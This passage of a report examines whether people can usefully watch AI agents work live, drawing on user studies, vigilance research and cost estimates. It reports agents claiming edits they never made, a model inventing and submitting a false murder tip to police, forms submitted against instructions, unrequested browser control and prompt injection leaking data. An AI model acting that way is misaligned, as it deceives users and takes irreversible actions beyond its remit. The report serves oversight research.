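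- Add a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant called TangleTown to the cart.
- Find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site and save their names and links in an alphabetical file.
- Work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits.

Seven of the 12 participants used the live view to check the agent's work, seven used screenshots, and six used the text. Most combined two or more sources. The researchers did not report how long anyone looked, so one glance at the browser could count as much as close attention. Eight participants wanted to do something else while the agent ran and review its work afterward, largely because the agent was slow.

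Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the participants and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium prices in ten of twelve. Only one of the ten recipe lists was fully correct, but the researchers also accepted three that differed from the expected answer because they seemed reasonable. One participant noticed an error and decided it didn't matter. In most of the wrong lists, the agent had not scrolled through the appetiser section, even though its heading was on the screen.

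The one failed pizza order shows that the text log may not match the browser. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. This participant was not among the seven who used the live view for checking, and a look at the cart would have been enough to catch the error.

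In six runs of the aquarium task, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants realised this. Magentic-UI prompted one, and the other happened to be watching at the right time. Both then asked for resident prices, which the agent failed to provide.

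Watching did reveal a hidden assumption, but by luck, and it didn't lead to a correct answer. When three tasks are running, a person who watches one at a time misses about two-thirds of the activity. People also let problems pass that they had noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but chose to trust it anyway.

### How long people spend with a computer-use agent

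In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how long people spend checking on an agent. They asked 30 people, aged about 23 on average, to solve two-digit sums while a computer-use agent copied student scores into a spreadsheet. The agent's window lay behind the window with the sums, and participants could not rearrange them, so they had to bring the agent's window forward to see it properly. This makes window focus a better measure of looking here than it would be in most people's usual setup.

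With an ordinary chat interface, participants switched tasks about 13 times in an eight-minute session and spent about 13 seconds monitoring the agent each time. If every switch was to the agent, they monitored it for a little under three minutes, or roughly a third of the session. Two other versions, which added a small status window, did not significantly change either number.

Most people would probably watch an agent at home less than a third of the time. Chang and colleagues instructed the agent to plant two errors in every column of 16 scores. Participants gained 3 points for each correct score and lost 12 for each wrong one. The researchers chose that penalty after trial runs in which people overlooked errors with a smaller penalty and were reluctant to use the agent with a larger one. How often people check therefore seems to depend heavily on what they stand to lose. The pizza customer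 has no score to protect and doesn't know whether the agent has made any errors.

Before this experiment, the same researchers surveyed 15 users of generative AI and observed three experts on computer-use agents. Twelve of these participants moved on to other work during long or complex tasks. Some occasionally switched back with Alt+Tab, and one kept the tool on a second monitor. Another read Claude's to-do list and then left it to work. One expert had a computer-use agent produce stock charts every week in the background. Most of the other habits involve tools that write text, make images or generate code, so they are only weak evidence of what people do with a browser agent.

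### How often people step in

The best figures for agents that work on ordinary websites are counts of interventions. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 400 task runs from 20 people who used an agent in their own Chrome browser. Each person did ten assigned tasks, such as finding a flight from Phoenix to Miami, and ten of their own. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over.

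The users carried out about 22% of the steps in assigned tasks and 16% in their own tasks, according to the paper's summary table. But its step totals, 1,476 by people and 2,748 by the agent, imply about 35%. By either measure, people did a substantial part of the work themselves rather than handing over the task and leaving.

Huq and colleagues sorted the 20 users into four groups by how they intervened:

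- **Takeover** users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- **Hands-on** users stepped in often and traded control back and forth with the agent.
- **Collaborative** users made short corrections, earlier in the task, and then handed control back.
- **Hands-off** users let the agent complete most tasks alone, and the researchers left them out of a later experiment because their runs contained no interventions to predict.

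The researchers call this last style "hands-off supervision", but the log doesn't show whether these users were supervising. They may have followed every step and been satisfied, or they may have been reading something else. The researchers also set the number of groups at four in advance, so that number is not a finding.

Some of the reasons people gave for stepping in imply that they were watching. Participants who asked for toothpaste sometimes realised that they cared about the brand only when they saw the agent going for the wrong one. Others stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they had seen in an earlier attempt. But the study's circumstances encouraged them to keep watching. They were paid to take part, the agent invited them to review each step, and they could try a task up to three times and choose which run to submit. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and struggled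 with drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs. With a better agent, people would have fewer reasons to step in and probably to watch.

### Interruptions of a coding agent

Much more data exists for coding agents, which mostly work with text and files. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who have used its coding agent, Claude Code, for around 10 sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupt it in about 9%. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes over about three months, ending in early January 2026.

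Experienced users also approve fewer actions individually. Newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to some form of active monitoring, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the interruption rate could rise without anyone watching more closely. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users also have less need to interrupt, because Claude's default settings make it stop for approval. Some interruptions don't require close watching, since a person can notice that an agent is slow without following what it does. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing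 technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

Anthropic also estimates that 73% of the actions agents take through its developer service have a human "in the loop", which can mean giving instructions or approving a step and doesn't require anyone to look at a screen. Claude judged each action separately, using the instructions and conversation that came with it. Anthropic treats the estimate as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. None of these percentages measures the share of browser tasks that people watch.

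### What people do while they wait

Pu and colleagues' logs cover 56 waits without Sidecar, with a median length of 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's tab in 26 of them. They spent 35% of their waiting time on other tabs, a figure that excludes time in other programs, which the researchers counted separately. Participants who were on the agent's tab were not always watching. Some read the agent's reasoning or code, while others thought about what to do next or sat idle. Those who left shopped for a gift, answered a manager's questions or browsed lunch menus. Participants were sharing the agent's tab with a researcher and thinking aloud, which would make most people more attentive than usual.

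The same team interviewed 12 people who used agents every day, mainly for coding, research and making images or video. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. Eleven said they switched to other work, so most of them evidently did both. They found it hard to choose between the two because they couldn't predict how long the agent would take. One said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". This person regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

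*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* gives a different impression. In July and August 2025, researchers from Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of whom also worked there. The developers said they rarely monitored a coding agent while it worked. Most never made a point of looking at its reasoning, and they skimmed it when they did look. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns.

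The researchers suspect that this is because developers split large jobs into small pieces. The agent soon finishes each piece, so developers can review the result instead. Correcting an agent halfway also seemed to help little. One developer found that the agent "doesn't get back on track" after a correction, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Pu's interviewees and these developers don't necessarily contradict each other. One person might describe a few glances during a one-minute wait as "often watching", while another might not count them as monitoring at all. The developers could also read and test the code before anyone used it, which was a good alternative to watching. Someone whose agent is booking a flight may have no time to check the booking before it takes effect.

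### Users' accounts of supervising agents

Other users describe supervision as constant work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who wrote, "I babysit most of [the agent]'s actions," and complained that this took several times longer than doing the job alone. Mittal and colleagues gathered 163,487 posts from eight communities, the largest of which were mostly about coding or running models on one's own computer. A language model identified 4,367 in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user had not wanted or expected.

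These posts contained 6,623 separate failures. In the most common kind, which made up 15%, the agent kept running without making progress. A person who checked in occasionally would have a fair chance of noticing this. In another 10%, agents reported actions they had not taken. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed it.

Posts of this kind can't show how often agents fail or how often people watch them, because people tend to write about unusual or annoying experiences and can only write about failures they noticed. The second limitation may matter more. In July and August 2026, the researchers showed 73 experienced users examples of different failures and asked how serious and how noticeable each would be. The failures they considered most serious were generally those they thought hardest to notice, such as bypassing a security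 control or taking a drastic step without asking.

The survey also gives reason for caution about interviews, because people who forget an agent's failures may also misremember how often they watched it. When the researchers first asked participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind under study. Once they saw examples, people recognised many more from their own experience. Of the 16 who rated excessive flattery or apology by an agent, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

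### Agents that work while the user is away

People can watch an agent only when the product displays its work. Google's first version of Project Mariner worked only in the active tab of the user's own browser, so its work was visible to anyone who stayed at the computer. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps working even when the user's devices are off, and pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

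People can open the browser only while they have a device on, so someone whose devices are off sees nothing between the agent's pauses. In the pizza example, the customer might turn their phone back on and find a request to approve the payment. They could still stop the order, but the agent would already have chosen the pizza, accepted the old address and typed the phone number into the form.

Since August 2026, the cloud browser has also worked on some websites that require a login, and a sign-in can be reused for later tasks. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* notes that the session stays active on a remote computer "while your laptop is shut in a bag". The agent can then work in the user's accounts when no one can see it.

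A product can also give people fewer reasons to return to the live view. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, as continuing by itself once the user has started a task. A Comet user could watch, but might never get a request that brought them back. ChatGPT agent, by contrast, asked for approval before sensitive steps.

Running several agents at once further reduces how much people can watch, even if they stay. With ten tasks running in the cloud version of Project Mariner, a user who watched one browser at a time without looking away would have seen about a tenth of the work.

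## Can people keep their attention on an agent's screen?

Someone can watch an agent's browser for the whole task and still miss a wrong address at the checkout. Psychologists have studied failures like this since the Second World War, first in radar operators and later in airport screeners, radiologists and pilots. Their work gives several reasons to expect people to watch an agent badly, although a browser differs from a radar screen in important ways.

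### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen searched for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay by watching a radar screen for small blips. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more they missed. In their review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe how the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate the problem in 1943 and built a laboratory version of the job. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps.

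*Vigilance and Target Detection*, an early-1990s review written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15 minutes. Hemmerich and colleagues caution that this pattern is a group average, which one person's attention rarely follows closely.

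The display strongly affects how many signals people miss. They miss more when ordinary events come quickly or at irregular intervals, when a signal could appear anywhere, and when it vanishes quickly. The benefit of showing a signal for longer levels off at about four seconds. A live view has most of these drawbacks. For example, the agent may pause for ten seconds and then fill in three fields at once, anywhere on the page.

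The evidence is mixed for people who run several agents. In one experiment, participants who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal onward. Other researchers had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, but those participants missed signals throughout.

### Exhaustion or boredom?

Psychologists still disagree about why attention declines. According to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, the predominant account is that attention uses limited mental resources, which a long watch depletes faster than the person can restore them. Evidence for this account is that the decline tends to be steeper when the signal is harder to recognise, and that lack of sleep makes it worse.

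The rival explanation is underload, meaning that so little happens that the mind drifts. People report more unrelated thoughts as a session goes on. They also often do better when researchers make the task more varied or engaging, even though this should tire them faster if depletion were the only cause.

Hemmerich and colleagues describe several attempts to reconcile the two. In one, the supply of attention stays constant, but people gradually lose control over where it goes, and daydreaming takes a growing share. In another, people unconsciously weigh the value of watching against that of doing something else. One study found a marked decline when mental load was low or high but none when it was moderate, though this result does not always replicate.

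The explanations suggest that a live view should give viewers breaks if they are depleted, or something to do, such as choosing between products, if they are bored. The idea that people weigh watching against other things they could be doing seems to fit agents best. Unlike radar operators, who had no other job during the watch, people hand a task to an agent because they would rather do something else.

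### When mistakes are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the first experiment on it in visual search, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

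Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. People could tell targets from other items about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they required more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large (1.8 standard deviations), though small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true figure may be lower.

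The shift was also larger when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. An agent's user rarely gets such prompt feedback. A pizza arrives half an hour after the agent orders it, and an unwanted subscription may go unnoticed for a month. The laboratory figure could therefore overstate how much rarity affects someone watching an agent.

Boredom may be part of the explanation here too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence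 effect, though the researchers don't attribute all of the effect to it.

The result from Dewis and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the one from Caruso and colleagues. In the Dewis study, participants whose minds had wandered also reported more targets that weren't there, so they had become worse at telling targets from non-targets. Across the 29 publications that Caruso and colleagues reviewed, making targets rarer did not reliably have that effect. Dewis and colleagues also had to rely on participants' own reports of what they had been thinking about.

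### Hits, false alarms and the decision to stop

In signal detection theory, the two things Caruso and colleagues separated are called sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how well a person can tell a mistake from a harmless step. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person needs before objecting.

Suppose that each step of an agent's work leaves the viewer with an impression of how wrong it looks. These impressions vary, but mistakes on average look worse than harmless steps, by an amount d′. If both sets of impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the viewer objects whenever an impression exceeds c, then:

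- hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The hit rate is the share of mistakes the viewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless steps they object to.

The figures in the table are for d′ = 2 and an agent that makes one mistake for every 50 harmless steps. The last column shows how many needless interruptions would have to be as harmful as one missed mistake for each criterion to minimize total harm.

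| Criterion (c) | Mistakes caught | False alarms in 50 harmless steps | Cost of a missed mistake that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | About 8 | 50 needless interruptions |
| 1 | 50% | About 1 | About 7 |
| 2 | 16% | Fewer than 0.1 | About 1 |

A viewer with a criterion of 0 interrupts the agent needlessly about eight times for each mistake it makes. Most people would soon become more tolerant. At a criterion of 1, they would interrupt needlessly only about once per mistake, but they would miss half of the mistakes. This can be sensible if the worst outcome is a medium pizza instead of a large one, since preventing that may not be worth seven more interruptions. But someone who has learned to be tolerant over many pizza orders may be just as tolerant when the agent books a nonrefundable flight.

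The vigilance decrement, the decline in detections over time, is also often due to a rising criterion, meaning that people need more evidence before they report a signal. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from noise, falls mainly in very demanding conditions, such as when signals are hard to make out, events come quickly or the task burdens memory. Watching an agent can involve all of these, since the viewer has to compare a fast-changing page with a request they may have typed some time ago.

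Warning people to be careful may lower their criterion, so that they catch more mistakes but also raise more false alarms. A clearer display could help them catch more mistakes with fewer false alarms. If highlighting the delivery address raised d′ from 2 to 3, a viewer with a criterion of 1 would catch 69% of mistakes instead of 50%, and would raise a false alarm on about one in 160 harmless steps instead of about one in 50.

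All these figures apply only to a viewer who sees every step. In the Sidekick experiment, people spent roughly a third of their time monitoring. If a viewer saw a random third of the steps, their hit rate would fall from 84% to 28%, or from 50% to 17%.

### Watching a machine that usually works

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises her argument that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, monitoring for the unexpected, while their skill at the work fades. Someone who always lets an agent order dinner may forget that the pizzeria's site fills in an old address.

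People may also check a system less because it usually works, which is known as automation complacency. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested this in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* with 24 adults and a simple flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a symbol on target and managed the fuel by hand. Meanwhile, a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults, which occurred 16 times every ten minutes. When the computer missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to spot it and press a key.

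For one group, the computer consistently caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of the participants and 9 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants in the second group soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed, while those in the first group caught far fewer. Within the first group, it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 9 faults or 14. People seem to have become complacent more because the computer's reliability was constant than because it was high.

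In the second experiment of *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people who only had to watch the gauges caught the faults the computer missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This result may differ from Mackworth's because a gauge stayed wrong for up to ten seconds, while a double jump was over in an instant.

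Someone who only watches an agent might therefore be good at catching mistakes that stay on the screen, such as a wrong address. But people usually use an agent so they can do other work, which is when complacency appeared. Agents may also be less consistent than the computer in the first group, since they can handle one website easily and struggle with the next. That could keep users alert if they notice the failures. But users will see fewer failures as agents improve.

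*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), extends Bainbridge's argument. Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*. They start from the view that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output, so someone has to assess its actions while it runs. That person must follow a plan, judge each step and foresee its consequences, often while answering so many approval requests that they stop reading them. As the agent takes over more of the work, they argue, the person gets less practice, loses track of what is going on and becomes worse at overseeing it.

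The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well and train the next version on it. If tired users approve any summary that reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, simplified summaries, which make users even less likely to look closely.

The paper reports no experiment of its own, and much of the evidence it cites comes from writing and programming. Its argument is strongest for work that takes expertise, such as reviewing code. It is weaker for simple checks, such as reading one's own address, though a person who no longer fills in forms may forget which parts of a form tend to go wrong.

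Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

### From the laboratory to the browser

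Many browser tasks are too short for the classic vigilance decrement. According to *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, researchers study it in tasks that last from 40 minutes to several hours. Pu and colleagues recorded waits that typically lasted little more than a minute. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before intervention. The decrement is a more serious concern for products such as ChatGPT Work, which can spend hours on a project.

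However, expectations can carry over from one short session to the next. The tank-crew review describes several studies in which people trained with frequent signals later did better than people trained with rare ones, regardless of how common signals were in the test. Someone who has watched 30 faultless orders may look less carefully at the thirty-first, even if it takes only two minutes.

A person watching an agent handle their own order has advantages over Mackworth's participants, because they know what they asked for and will have to live with the result. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study in which people examined mammograms for signs of cancer, a high-stakes task, and their sensitivity did not fall over time. They also discuss the psychologist Peter Hancock's argument that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, because it arises when someone else imposes the watch.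 If he is right, people who choose to watch an agent should do better than people who are required to by OpenAI's watch mode.

An agent's mistakes are harder to recognise than the signal in Mackworth's experiment, where participants waited for one kind of jump from one pointer. An agent can choose the wrong size, accept an old address, add a subscription or misread the request, and the viewer doesn't know in advance which to look for. When a signal could appear in several places, people concentrate on the most likely one. Someone watching an agent order a pizza may check the total every time and never look at the address, or may follow the agent's pointer and ignore the rest of the page, which is called attentional tunnelling.

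*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that Mackworth's double jumps were also brief, while the images in search experiments typically stay until the viewer moves on. A live view falls in between, because the checkout page stays still for a while but the agent decides when to leave it.

Supervised driving is probably the closest comparison outside the laboratory. A driver-assistance system usually acts correctly, and the driver has to watch a changing scene and step in when the system fails. Hemmerich and colleagues answer Hancock by citing studies of automated driving in which people became worse at detecting critical events over time. It would be unwise to apply the rates of decline from those studies to people watching an agent's screen, because a driver faces physical danger and is not supposed to be doing anything else.

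An experiment described by Caruso and colleagues also complicates the evidence on rarity, because people showed the low-prevalence effect in spotting road hazards only if they received feedback on their answers. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists security-camera monitoring among the jobs in which the decrement occurs. Monitoring security cameras seems more like watching a live view than spotting road hazards does, but a guard doesn't know what the people on the screen are trying to do.

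### Measurements with AI agents

No study appears to have measured whether people become worse at detecting mistakes the longer they watch an agent's streamed screen. Such a study would need many trials, because rare mistakes provide little data. Dewis and colleagues had to show each person 1,420 displays to include 142 with a target. The planted errors in the Sidekick experiment were probably far more frequent than those a typical user sees, which may have kept participants unusually alert.

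The closest measurement concerns finished code rather than a live screen. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one that visibly failed its automatic checks, and one with a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

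Participants found and fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, the opposite of a vigilance decrement. But the researchers had shown them their results between the rounds, so the improvement suggests that people can adapt to supervising an agent, at least when someone points out what they missed. The form of the defect mattered even more, with the share fixed ranging from 8% in one task to 75% in another.

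Participants had little sense of when they had missed the defect. When they missed it and rated their confidence, they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Participants with more programming skill caught more defects, but those with more experience of AI agents did not.

A visible failure may sharpen attention for a short time. Participants caught 50% of silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one in 11 (9%) when a correct program came in between. The 9% comes from only six people, and it is far below the 39% that participants caught when the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round. If the sharper attention had simply faded, the rate would probably not have fallen so far below 39%, so the 9% may be partly chance.

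The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses, but these did not reliably show whether someone was about to catch a defect. Time on task was a better guide, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. They could take that time because the code stayed on the screen unchanged. Someone watching a live view would have to pause the agent to look for as long.

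## Which mistakes must be caught while the agent is working?

Few people will pause an agent on every page and study it for ten minutes, so a user who wants to watch has to choose what to watch for. The wrong pizza in the basket can wait until the agent has finished. A message to the wrong person can't, because that person may read it within seconds. Mistakes like the message are the main argument for a live view, but the argument works only if four things are true of the same mistake:

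1. The action is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects, or only at substantial cost.
2. The harm occurs before the agent hands over its finished result.
3. A person who is watching can recognise the mistake in time to stop it.
4. No cheaper safeguard would have stopped it.

Users don't need to watch the agent work to catch mistakes that they can undo later or that a spending limit set in advance would block.

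### Which actions can a user undo?

Much of what an agent does in a browser, such as scrolling or sorting a list of flights, leaves nothing to undo. Actions that change something fall roughly into six groups:

| Action | Example of a mistake | How the user can undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and carts | A medium pizza in the basket | Change or remove the item | Nothing |
| Cancellable bookings | A hotel room for the wrong night | Cancel before the deadline | A fee, or a higher price for the right night |
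| Payments | A nonrefundable flight on the wrong day | Ask the airline for an exception | Some or all of the cost |
| Messages | A question about pay, sent to the wrong colleague | Delete it, if the service allows that | Whatever the colleague has already read |
| Deletions | An album of photos mistaken for duplicates | Restore it from a bin or backup | A total loss if no copy exists |
| Disclosures | A phone number typed into the wrong site | No reliable way | The number, in someone else's hands |

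The same click can be harmless on one site and irreversible on another. Saving a calendar entry with no guests is like saving a draft, but if the entry has guests, saving it may send them all an invitation. Colleagues can see a draft in a shared document as the agent types it.

Many actions are reversible only for a while. A pizzeria may cancel an order until the cook starts on it, and a hotel may refund a room until the Friday before the stay. A user who checks the agent's work promptly can still cancel either one, but someone who leaves the agent to work overnight may find in the morning that the deadline has passed.

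The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed used agents for tasks from most of these groups, such as ordering takeaway food, posting on social media, scheduling WeChat messages and unlocking shared bicycles. The researchers count wrong items, wrong quantities and misdirected messages among the harmful outcomes of such tasks. A shop may take back an extra item, but the sender of a misdirected message depends on the recipient's discretion.

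How the agent acts also affects how much a user can recover. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* contrasts clicks with commands and direct calls to other software, which combine many small steps into one. Commands are often easier to log and review afterwards, but one mistaken command can do more damage. An agent that deletes files by clicking might remove one wrong photo before somebody notices, while a mistaken command could remove the whole folder at once.

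### Harm before the finished result

A check at the end can still prevent the harm from an irreversible action if that harm comes late. The unwanted coffee subscription costs nothing extra until the second bag arrives, so a user who reads the receipt that evening can cancel it without losing any more money than one who spotted the ticked box during the run.

Disclosures don't leave that time, because code on the page can read what the agent types into a form before anyone presses "Submit". Address fields that suggest complete addresses often send the first few characters to a server to find matches. Some online shops save half-completed forms so that they can email people who leave without buying. Many other pages keep the text in the browser until the user submits it, but the live view looks the same in both cases.

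This is why OpenAI's guides treat typing sensitive data as transmitting it. Clearing the field afterwards doesn't retrieve the data. The pizzeria needs the customer's phone number anyway, so sending it early does little harm. It matters much more if the agent has followed a misleading advertisement to a copy of the pizzeria's site, or if a prompt injection has caused it to enter the number somewhere else.

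Messages and deletions can also cause harm before the agent finishes, particularly in long tasks. If an agent spends three hours organising a conference and emails the speakers the wrong date in the first ten minutes, some may have bought train tickets before it reports back.

Some effects never appear in the finished result. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the software developer Willison (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar. Willison walked away and came back a few minutes later to see the agent open a Firefox window and go to the faulty part of the page. Later it also opened Safari. Willison had not told the agent to use browser automation and had assumed that it couldn't control a window that way.

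The coding agent's explanation of the scrollbar could have been complete and correct without mentioning either browser. Opening a window on the user's own computer is harmless, but an agent could also report the right hotel without mentioning that it had created accounts on four booking sites. The user would have to see those steps on the screen or read about them in the action trace, and by then the sites would have the user's details.

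### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model filled in and submitted the tip form for a real case on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. This is close to what people who favour live observation fear.

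The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," and described a sighting of "someone matching the description" on a street that the model had taken from the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), drawing on the company's account, notes that the model invented the sighting and that the page contained no description of the killer.

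The fake murder tip did little damage. Police said their system had flagged it as spam and it never reached the centre that vets tips, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action. The company judges that the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". That seems to describe the outcome fairly, but in Philadelphia the outcome depended on a spam filter that Anthropic did not control. If the form had included a name, a phone number and a more convincing story, detectives might have gone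 to interview people on that street.

The incident happened in an automated test with no consumer watching a live view, so it can't show how often a user would catch such a mistake, but it helps test the four conditions. Nobody could unsend the tip, which went out during the run, long before anyone reviewed the work. A person who read the form before the model submitted it would have needed no expertise to see that an AI system had witnessed nothing.

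The case for watching live is weaker when easier safeguards are available. Because the tip sat unread, a tester who reviewed the record the next morning could have warned the police before anyone acted on it, which would have prevented nearly as much harm as stopping the click. Anthropic could also have run the test on copies of websites or blocked the test browser from submitting forms. After the discovery, it shut down the automated process, added a validation step for future tests and turned off internet access for all its internal testing until it has confirmed that its monitoring works. Turning off access keeps forms from reaching a real police department whether or not anyone is watching, but it isn't an option for a customer who wants an agent to order a real pizza.

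### Recognising the mistake

The false tip would have been easy to recognise because the whole mistake was on the screen in plain English. Other irreversible mistakes are less visible. A well-worded message may be addressed to the wrong one of two colleagues called Anna. Before a deletion, the screen may show only "12 items selected", so the viewer can't tell whether they include the only copy of something. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* points out that even a small icon or checkbox can have disproportionately large consequences.

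A viewer may also recognise the error but misjudge which click is final. In a related Anthropic test, Claude had to fill in forms on a government website and stop before submitting them. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude submitted forms several times because it was "expecting there to be an additional confirmation page". Many websites have such a page, so a person watching might also have waited for one before objecting.

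Disclosures are even harder to catch in time. By the time the viewer sees a phone number in a form field, the site may already have it. The viewer would need to step in earlier, when the agent opens a site with an unfamiliar address, but nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. Even a viewer who notices the address needs enough time to stop the agent.

### What is watching worth?

A user can estimate the value of watching a task by multiplying three numbers:

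value of watching = p(error) × p(catch) × loss avoided

Here p(error) is the chance that the agent makes a harmful mistake, p(catch) is the chance that the viewer notices and stops it, and the loss avoided is how much worse off the user would have been otherwise. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the agent makes such a mistake in 2% of tasks and a viewer catches 10% of these mistakes. The catch rate could be that low if the viewer looks at the screen a third of the time, recognises half of the mistakes they see and stops 60% of those before the click.

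The last column of the table converts each value into watching time, assuming the user's time is worth €15 an hour.

| Loss avoided | Value of watching | Time it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | €0.01 | About 2 seconds |
| €200 | €0.40 | 96 seconds |
| €50,000 | €100 | 6 hours and 40 minutes |

If a mistake would waste €5 on a pizza, watching the agent isn't worth the time it takes to open the browser. If it would waste €200 on a flight, watching is worth about a minute and a half of the user's time, which may be less than the task takes. The user would do better to look only at the payment page. If 15 seconds there raised the chance of catching a mistake to 50%, the check would be worth €2 and would take about 6 cents' worth of time.

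Watching the agent all day would not adequately protect a €50,000 payment, such as the deposit on a house. A viewer who catches 10% of mistakes misses the other 90%, so the user still faces an average loss of 0.02 × 0.90 × €50,000, or €900. Although watching is worth more for large payments than for small ones, a sensible user would take over the browser and make this payment themselves.

The loss avoided is also smaller than the full cost of the mistake if the user might discover and reverse it later. Suppose an agent books the wrong hotel room, which would waste €200. In four cases out of five, the user notices from the booking email and cancels for a €5 fee. If the user doesn't watch the agent, the mistake then costs an average of 0.2 × €200 + 0.8 × €5 = €44, and the value of watching falls from €0.40 to about €0.09. For a nonrefundable room, the email would come too late and the value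 would stay at €0.40.

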